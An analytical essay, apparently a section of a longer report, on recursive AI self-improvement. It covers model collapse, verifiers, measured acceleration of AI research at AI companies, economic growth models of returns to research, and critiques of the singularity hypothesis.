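If a model learns from text that an earlier model wrote, and the next model learns from its text, rare material tends to disappear. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a particular disease, and each new model trains on 1,000 texts by the one before. Even if each model reproduces the frequencies in its data exactly, the chance that the first batch never mentions the disease is

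$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

Once the disease is gone, no later model can recover it from this data. The chance that it has disappeared by the tenth generation is about 84%.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse, the degradation of models trained on earlier models' output, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each generation of a small language model on text produced by the previous one. When asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in every generation's training data greatly reduced the damage. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the loss of rare material as well documented, but considers a collapse caused by AI text spreading across the internet speculative.

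Fresh human data is one remedy, and a good verifier is another. A model that writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and trains only on the correct ones gains new information about which solutions were correct. The rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero the same kind of check. Without such a check, a model repeats its own mistakes. Even with a verifier, a model that keeps only its most common type of correct solution may forget the others.

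### Tasks without clear scores

The original Darwin Gödel Machine worked well on programming but had a median score of zero when *Hyperagents* tested it on predicting paper acceptances. After people rewrote its improvement instructions for that task, it scored 0.59. Zhang and colleagues explain that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code. Getting better at poetry would not help a system do that.

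Letting the improver change itself raised the score on predicting paper acceptances to 0.71 without any rewriting by people. The researchers chose this task because nobody can say objectively which papers deserve acceptance, and they tested the predictions against conferences' actual decisions. This is a reasonable way to use human judgement as a verifier, though a system that predicts those decisions well may not write useful reviews.

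In *EvoLM* (2026), a model writes its own scoring criteria for each question and then trains on the resulting scores. A small separate model, which stays fixed, checks whether the criteria help distinguish better answers from worse ones. The training loop needs no human scores, but the criteria could still reward answers that only look good.

### Why mathematics and code improved first

A computer can check in seconds, without human help, whether a program passes its tests. Proof-checking software does the same for mathematical proofs. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) argues that verification, more than capability, determines which subjects self-improvement can work in, so the way to extend it is to build more verifiers. The experiments fit this argument well. AI systems already do much of the coding in AI laboratories, which is another sign that coding is well suited to self-improvement.

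Even in AI research, some experiments are slow. Shi and colleagues contrast five-minute experiments on small models with training runs that last weeks. One machine can complete 288 five-minute tests in a day but only 26 two-week tests in a year. A self-improvement loop may therefore progress quickly on small models but much more slowly on the large ones that determine whether AI reaches human level.

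Improvements at other kinds of work take even longer to evaluate. AIDE²'s main run produced seven successive improvements. If it took six months to find out whether each change made an AI a better manager, seven successive improvements would take at least three and a half years. Testing many proposals at once wouldn't shorten that minimum, because each improvement builds on the last.

Verification is easier in one respect if the goal is to match an average person. Verifying superhuman management may be very hard, but millions of people can recognise ordinary competence, and developers can train systems on their judgements. Developers would still need those judgements for every important kind of cognitive work, or else a system that learns unfamiliar work from as little feedback as a person does. A coding loop might discover such a system, since learning algorithms are programs, but its verifier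 would have to measure how well the system learns new jobs, not just its score on programming tests.

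## How much AI research do AI systems now do, and has it sped up progress?

Claude now writes most of the new code at Anthropic. By itself, this is weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, because people often run together four different quantities:

1. the share of code that AI writes
2. the share of research tasks that AI completes
3. how much more a researcher gets done with AI's help
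4. how quickly AI systems improve

Any of these can rise a lot while the next hardly moves. AI could write 90% of a laboratory's code while its researchers spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish. Researchers could complete three times as many projects without improving the company's models any faster, if the extra projects were ones nobody had thought worth doing before. Amplification depends on how quickly AI systems improve, which is also the hardest of the four to measure.

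### Amdahl's law

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process. If AI takes over a fraction $f$ of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does that work $s$ times as fast, the whole process becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times as fast. Suppose AI automates 80% of the work and does it in no time at all. A project that used to take 100 days still takes 20, because the remaining work hasn't changed, so the gain is at most fivefold. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, the gain falls to about 3.6.

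The last few percent of the work therefore matter a great deal. If AI does its share instantly, automating the first half doubles the overall speed, and so does raising the automated share from 90% to 95%.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers were producing so much more code that reviewing it had become a bottleneck. Anthropic now also has Claude check every proposed change. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

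Amdahl's law can also understate the benefit, because people change what they do when part of their work becomes much faster. A researcher who can run an analysis in a minute may run fifty of them and notice something she would otherwise have missed.

### Who writes the code?

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. Some of the remaining code came from other automatic tools rather than people.

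The typical engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. In a simple model where research output grows as the cube root of the amount of useful code and everything else is unchanged, eight times as much useful code doubles output, since $8^{1/3} = 2$. If half of the code is padding, output rises only by a factor of $4^{1/3} \approx 1.6$.

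### Which research tasks can AI do?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. The blogger therandomarchivist writes in a piece titled *2027* that more than 90% of the tasks involved AI at least as a collaborator. The share of research done by AI therefore depends heavily on what counts as AI doing a task.

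OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts tasks by how long they would take a person. It estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Those success rates don't translate directly into time saved. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task herself. At a 23% success rate, the task takes her 159 minutes on average, which makes her about 1.1 times as fast as she would be without the agent. At 46%, it takes 117 minutes, which makes her about 1.5 times as fast.

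The averages also cover very different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs finished models. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

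Claude does best when people have set the goal. With each model release, Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and are not real training speed-ups.

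Anthropic also asked a team of Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it does when it learns from correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

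An AI system's ability to choose the next research step is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers was about to take an unproductive detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from five months earlier.

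But the person had chosen badly in all of these cases. In 127 other cases where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a quarter of a researcher's decisions are bad, Mythos Preview's suggestions would be better about 31% of the time overall. A researcher who could tell when its suggestions were better would benefit from asking for them, but would do worse by always following them.

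An outside study found a similar weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

Later benchmarks show progress at both execution and judgement. In RSI Arena, published in October 2026, ten AI agents each received a base language model and a budget for experiments. therandomarchivist reports that all ten trained their model into a working assistant, and that the best agent closed a median 76% of the gap to a reference model. TasteVal tests judgement about experiments. Performance has recently doubled about every three months on a measure of how well systems use computing power for experiments. On a stricter measure, the final quality they reach on a fixed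 budget, it has doubled about every 14.6 months.

### How much faster do researchers work?

Researchers at AI companies believe that AI greatly increases their output. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. By October, staff using the company's best internal model estimated about 12 times as much in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

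People can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that the programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had made them 19% slower.

The slowdown is out of date, because the programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. Their misjudgement is still worth taking seriously. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of $1.19/0.80 \approx 1.5$. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold, and their twelvefold gain about eightfold. This is only an illustration, since there is no particular reason to think the error would be the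 same.

METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a survey that Anthropic cited in a February risk report. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also considers the October polls very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers. Even accurate answers would not show that the whole company had sped up by the same amount.

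OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without. That is far below the other company's figure of twelve, but the two companies asked different questions, and OpenAI's researchers may have assumed they could still use weaker agents.

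Researchers' use of AI is growing quickly. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000. This is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't show how much of that use leads to better models.

### Has progress itself sped up?

METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

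The main public evidence on whether progress has sped up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other estimates vary a good deal. Some come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the figure from the Claude Opus 5.5 card, and Infobae gives the figure from the Claude Haiku 5.5 card. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports how METR's estimate changes with the choice of benchmarks and models.

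| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, with Anthropic's unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR's main figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

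The drop to 1.4 matters for judging AI progress in general. If Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, its models could improve twice as fast without the world's best models doing the same. Public scores fit that possibility. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score on Epoch AI's own index rose by about 16 points a year, close to the recent trend of 14. However, these scores leave out unreleased models, where Anthropic's acceleration is clearest.

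METR also points out that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. The earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR estimates that AI is responsible for 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate doesn't apply to late 2025, when other causes probably played a larger part.

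If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, other causes would have raised it to 1.2 without AI. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of $2/1.2 \approx 1.7$, not 2. METR was told that AI contributed mainly by assisting researchers, not by making advances by itself.

Outsiders can't properly check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

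METR is more independent than Anthropic's own staff. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

### What a doubling requires

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

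Researchers improve algorithms, but algorithms supply only part of the growth in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 3 and physical computing power a factor of 3.75. Two years of progress in one would mean growth of $11.25^2 \approx 127$-fold. If physical computing power still grew only 3.75-fold, algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of about 34, which would take about 3.2 years at the old rate of threefold a year. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

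Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $E$ matter equally, so algorithms improve at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{LE}$. If $E$ grows no faster than before, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which further increases the labour needed. She suggests that AI may now need to make researchers about ten times as productive, and notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff report.

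The answer depends heavily on her assumptions, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. If the exponent on labour were 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress would take only 4.8 times as much labour. AI might also help researchers learn more from each experiment, which would have the same effect as giving them more computing power.

Amdahl's law gives another reason for doubt. To make researchers ten times as fast at their old work, AI would have to take over at least 90% of it, even if AI did its share instantly. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's agents failing at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. I suspect that the gain is less than tenfold, and that either the acceleration is smaller than twofold or Anthropic achieved some of it in other ways. A tenfold gain is still possible, because Anthropic may have better internal agents and a failed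 attempt can still leave something useful.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used engineers' reported gains to calculate that each extra point on Epoch's index has raised research productivity by about 9%. In their model, acceleration sustains itself only if that figure is at least 15%. At 9% a point, a year's gain of 14 points would make researchers about 3.3 times as productive.

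### The twofold threshold

Anthropic has its own test for when AI has dramatically accelerated its research. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version of the company's safety policy, the test has two parts:

1. Anthropic observes, or expects, overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. It is plausible that the automation of AI research is responsible, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

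The word "expects" makes it possible to meet the threshold before the doubling has happened, which suits its purpose as an early warning.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In the Opus 5.5 system card in September, Anthropic again found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

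Anthropic changed its position in November, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company first told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the system card covers a single model and the announcement covers the company's research as a whole. The announcement is therefore evidence that Anthropic expects a doubling, but METR's measurements remain the better evidence that one may already have happened.

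## Would the self-improvement loop accelerate, fade or stall?

If the pace of AI research doubles, it could keep rising or stay at the new level. The self-improvement loop accelerates if each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, fades if each takes longer, and stalls if capability stops rising. Economists have long studied how research sustains growth even as good ideas become harder to find, and they have a model that separates acceleration from fading.

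### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. In the version for AI, $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given set of chips, and $L$ is the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If $\lambda = 0.5$, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If $\beta = 0$, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year, and if $\beta = 1$, by the same absolute amount.

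When people do all the research, $L$ grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI can do the research as well as people, more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. If $C$ is the number of chips that run them, then $L = CA$. As Ord shows, putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta} = kA^p, \qquad p = 1 + \lambda - \beta,$$

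where $k$ is constant as long as the number of chips is. If the growth exponent $p$ is above 1, growth accelerates so quickly that $A$ reaches infinity in a finite time. If $p = 1$, growth is exponential, and if $p$ is below 1, the percentage gains shrink.

People who try to measure this usually estimate a different number, the returns to research $r$, which is how many times $A$ doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In this model $r = \lambda/\beta$, so

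$$p - 1 = \lambda - \beta = \beta(r - 1).$$

Since $\beta$ is positive, $p$ is above 1 exactly when $r$ is. To test this, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asks in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* whether doubling research effort on algorithms, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. If it does, the same chips can do at least twice as much research, so the next doubling comes at least as soon.

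### What a fading loop can still do

Suppose that $A = 1$ at the start and $k = 1$ per year. The time needed to reach a given level of $A$ is

$$t = \frac{A^{1-p} - 1}{1 - p},$$

or $\ln A$ if $p = 1$.

| Gain in efficiency | Years if $p = 1.2$ | Years if $p = 1$ | Years if $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 1,000-fold | 3.7 | 6.9 | 15 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 4.7 | 14 | 74 |
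| Infinite | 5 | Never | Never |

At $p = 1.2$, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and at $p = 0.8$ it takes 15% more. The difference in total time is very large over a millionfold gain, but over a 32-fold gain the fading loop takes only twice as long as the accelerating one. Whether $p$ is above or below 1 may therefore matter much less for predicting whether AI will reach human level than for predicting whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

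By the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, a 32-fold gain in efficiency would add about 22 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index, more than the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to reach human level. The equation assumes that AI already supplies all the research labour, so it overestimates the gain from a loop that still depends on people.

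### Estimates of the returns

The simplest way to estimate $r$ is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be threefold a year, which gives

$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1.$$

That is exactly the borderline between acceleration and fading, and neither figure is accurate enough to tell which side is right. They also list other published estimates of efficiency growth, which give very different answers. The table holds growth in research input at threefold a year and assumes that $\lambda = 1$.

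| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | $r$ | Years for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | About 220 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 | 5.0 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 3.5-fold | All of AI software | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 10-fold | All of AI software | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The top row is a reason not to rely too much on the worked case. A loop with $r$ a little below 1 can close a finite gap in reasonable time, but a loop with $r = 0.37$ would fade too quickly to be of much use. The pretraining estimates are probably too low for this purpose, since they leave out gains from reinforcement learning and better agent software. The tenfold estimate includes those gains, but they are harder to measure.

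In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated returns for several kinds of software. Their median estimate for linear programming, a method of solving problems such as scheduling flights, was about 1.1. They fitted an equation with extra terms, so the number doesn't apply exactly to the simpler model. Returns in one kind of software may also be a poor guide to returns in another.

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more confident conclusion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They compared software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They found that software probably improved faster than the research effort grew, which would put $r$ above 1.

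An estimate of $r$ that counts only researchers leaves out the chips they used. If efficiency triples while the number of researchers doubles, $r$ appears to be 1.6. But if half of that progress came from having more chips, the return to researchers alone is only 0.8. We therefore can't use the estimate to predict what would happen if AI multiplied the number of researchers while the supply of chips stayed the same.

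### When experiments need chips

AI researchers learn mostly by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. A hundred times as many AI researchers would not be a hundred times as productive if they had to share the same chips.

How much they would add depends on how far labour $L$ can replace experimental computing $E$. Suppose both start at 1, and $L$ rises to 100 while $E$ stays the same.

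| How far labour can replace chips | Research output $R$ | Output when $L = 100$ | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely | $(L + E)/2$ | 50.5 | Unlimited |
| Partly | $\sqrt{LE}$ | 10 | Unlimited |
| Hardly | $2LE/(L + E)$ | 1.98 | 2 |

In the middle case, which Cotra also assumes, $R$ rises by a factor of only 1.4 when AI labour doubles, so the loop accelerates only if $r$, measured with labour and chips growing together, is above 2. In the bottom case, no value of $r$ can keep the loop accelerating, because research effort levels off while ideas continue to get harder to find.

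In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of labour and computing at AI companies to estimate which case is closest to the truth. One estimate suggests that labour can readily replace computing power, but another, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, suggests that it hardly can. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give randomly chosen teams extra labour or computing power and compare the results, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

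Better algorithms might remove the bottleneck. If an experiment requires a model of a certain ability and software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments. Effective computing power for experiments would then grow along with AI labour, and all three rows of the table would give the same result. But this helps much only if researchers can learn enough from experiments on small models, rather than having to test each idea on a model close in size to the largest ones.

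A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found faster algorithmic progress in large models than in small ones, which suggests that scale matters. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula $C = \min(A, T) \times T$, where $C$ is now capability and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 10, improving the algorithms ($A$) from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough computing power to exploit the improvement. They also offer a less discouraging explanation, which is that developers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers could look for different algorithms.

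AI could also increase the supply of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, adds an economic loop in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Progress in one research field also helps the others. Together, these loops can make growth explosive even when software research alone would not. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating 8% of tasks would double long-run economic growth in the model, and automating 13% would make it explosive. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods.

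The 13% figure looks surprisingly low because the model assumes that tasks only people can do don't hold back everything else. This assumption excludes the kind of bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure. An economic loop is also slower than a software loop because it requires building factories.

### Why generation time matters

In the equation $dA/dt = kA^p$, feedback is instantaneous. In practice, developers have to train and test a better system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one full round the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can run away to infinity.

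If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are. For runaway growth, an endless series of rounds has to fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up without limit. With $T_n$ for the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ for its gain, the two conditions are

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

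If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's illustration, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they don't, although they also become as short as you like. Whether $A$ becomes infinite in a finite time depends more on this difference than on the size of the gains. If round $n$ takes $1/n$ years, $A$ stays finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it by $2^A$. If round $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years, $A$ becomes infinite in a finite time, even if the round adds only $1/n$ to it.

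In practice, the time each round of self-improvement takes almost certainly has a minimum. An edit to agent software can take seconds, but a better pretraining run takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the slower parts don't change.

The loop could still be fast even if capability can't become infinite. If the first round takes six months, and each round doubles capability and takes half as long as the one before, capability would become infinite after a year. If no round can take less than a month, capability instead reaches 16 times its starting level after eleven and a half months and then doubles every month, a 4,096-fold increase each year.

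Ord sketches a plausible course for such a loop. Progress begins at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, settles into faster exponential growth when the rounds can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off. The standard equation can't produce this last phase, because with $p$ below 1 the gains become smaller but never stop. A stall has to come from something the equation leaves out, such as the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data.

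Some of those limits could apply before AI reaches human level. If nobody can reliably score a certain kind of work, unlimited computing power might not teach a system to do it. Ord therefore points out that effective compute could grow without limit and still not produce a system that matches people at everything.

The choice of measure can also make growth look more dramatic than it is. A system that makes one mistake in 100 tasks completes about 100 tasks per mistake, and one that makes one mistake in 1,000 completes about 1,000. A system that makes no mistakes has an infinite score, even though its accuracy is only 0.1 percentage points higher than the second system's. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat similarly. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task METR tests, not infinite intelligence.

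No finite run of data can prove that growth will become infinite by some date. If a capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, its growth would accelerate forever, but the capability would still be finite on any given date. Measurements of $r$ above 1 are evidence for acceleration, but Ord thinks knowing how far generation times can fall is just as important. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

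### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad doubts that growth would stay fast long enough for AI to far surpass people. He gives five reasons, and the growth model helps show how strong each one is.

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof, saying that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum digest of Thorstad's paper, replies that world economic growth has accelerated over the very long run, so further acceleration would not be extraordinary. The paper itself gives a good example of how this reasoning can go wrong. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. There are now a little over eight billion people, and the projection Thorstad cites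 levels off at about 11 billion.

His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. The model already includes this effect as $\beta$. The same commenter observes that progress can accelerate even though each doubling is harder than the last, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty.

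The semiconductor example shows how this can happen. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21.5 times over those 43 years. Research effort had to rise about eighteenfold to keep up that pace, which is 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an $r$ of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't by itself show that a loop would fade. But this value of $r$ doesn't mean that chips could have driven their own explosive improvement, since much of the effort consisted of expensive equipment and factories.

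Bottlenecks are a stronger objection, since Amdahl's law suggests that the steps that don't speed up will limit the whole process. Thorstad thinks that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible. Software efficiency as a whole shows no sign of nearing a limit yet, if it is still tripling each year. The need to run experiments on real chips is a more convincing bottleneck.

Thorstad's fourth reason is that hardware faces physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and the factories that make them cost billions of dollars. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect friction to turn runaway growth into an S-shaped curve. Physical limits rule out endless growth but not human-level intelligence, since the human brain achieves it on about 20 watts.

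Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anybody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

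This is a good reason not to read a millionfold gain in efficiency as a millionfold gain in intelligence, but it is less clear that it shows slow growth. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten. Ord notes that when chess programs' ratings rise linearly, their odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. The growth model avoids the problem by measuring how much research labour AI can supply.

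Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality, the comparison between Turing and an average person. It is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also argues that intelligence is different from the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

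Chalmers can avoid that confusion by talking only about design ability, as the more careful version of his argument does. But then the computer has to be good at design as well, and Turing's computer wasn't. It also becomes doubtful that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person.

### A weak version and a strong one

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Davidson have answered Thorstad and other sceptics by separating two hypotheses. The strong hypothesis, roughly the one Thorstad criticises, is that growth will keep accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability. The weak one is only that AI will make rapid progress once it can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, much better supported and much less vulnerable to the objections. They also defend the strong version, using data on machine learning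 and their own growth model.

The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a paper on the same criticisms, similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly produce changes that matter for safety within a short time.

Thorstad's argument is compatible with the weak version. He accepts that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten work that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". If today's systems are close to human level, his objections do little to show that a self-improvement loop couldn't get them there. But even a modest fall in productivity would compound if they are many rounds of improvement away.

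Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's argument for the strong version assumes that if better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, research labour doubles. One critic objected that copies of a single system lack the different training, ideas and backgrounds that separate people bring. If you ask five copies of a chatbot for research ideas, the best idea won't be five times as good as one copy's. A company staffed by copies of one engineer would share all of that engineer's blind spots.

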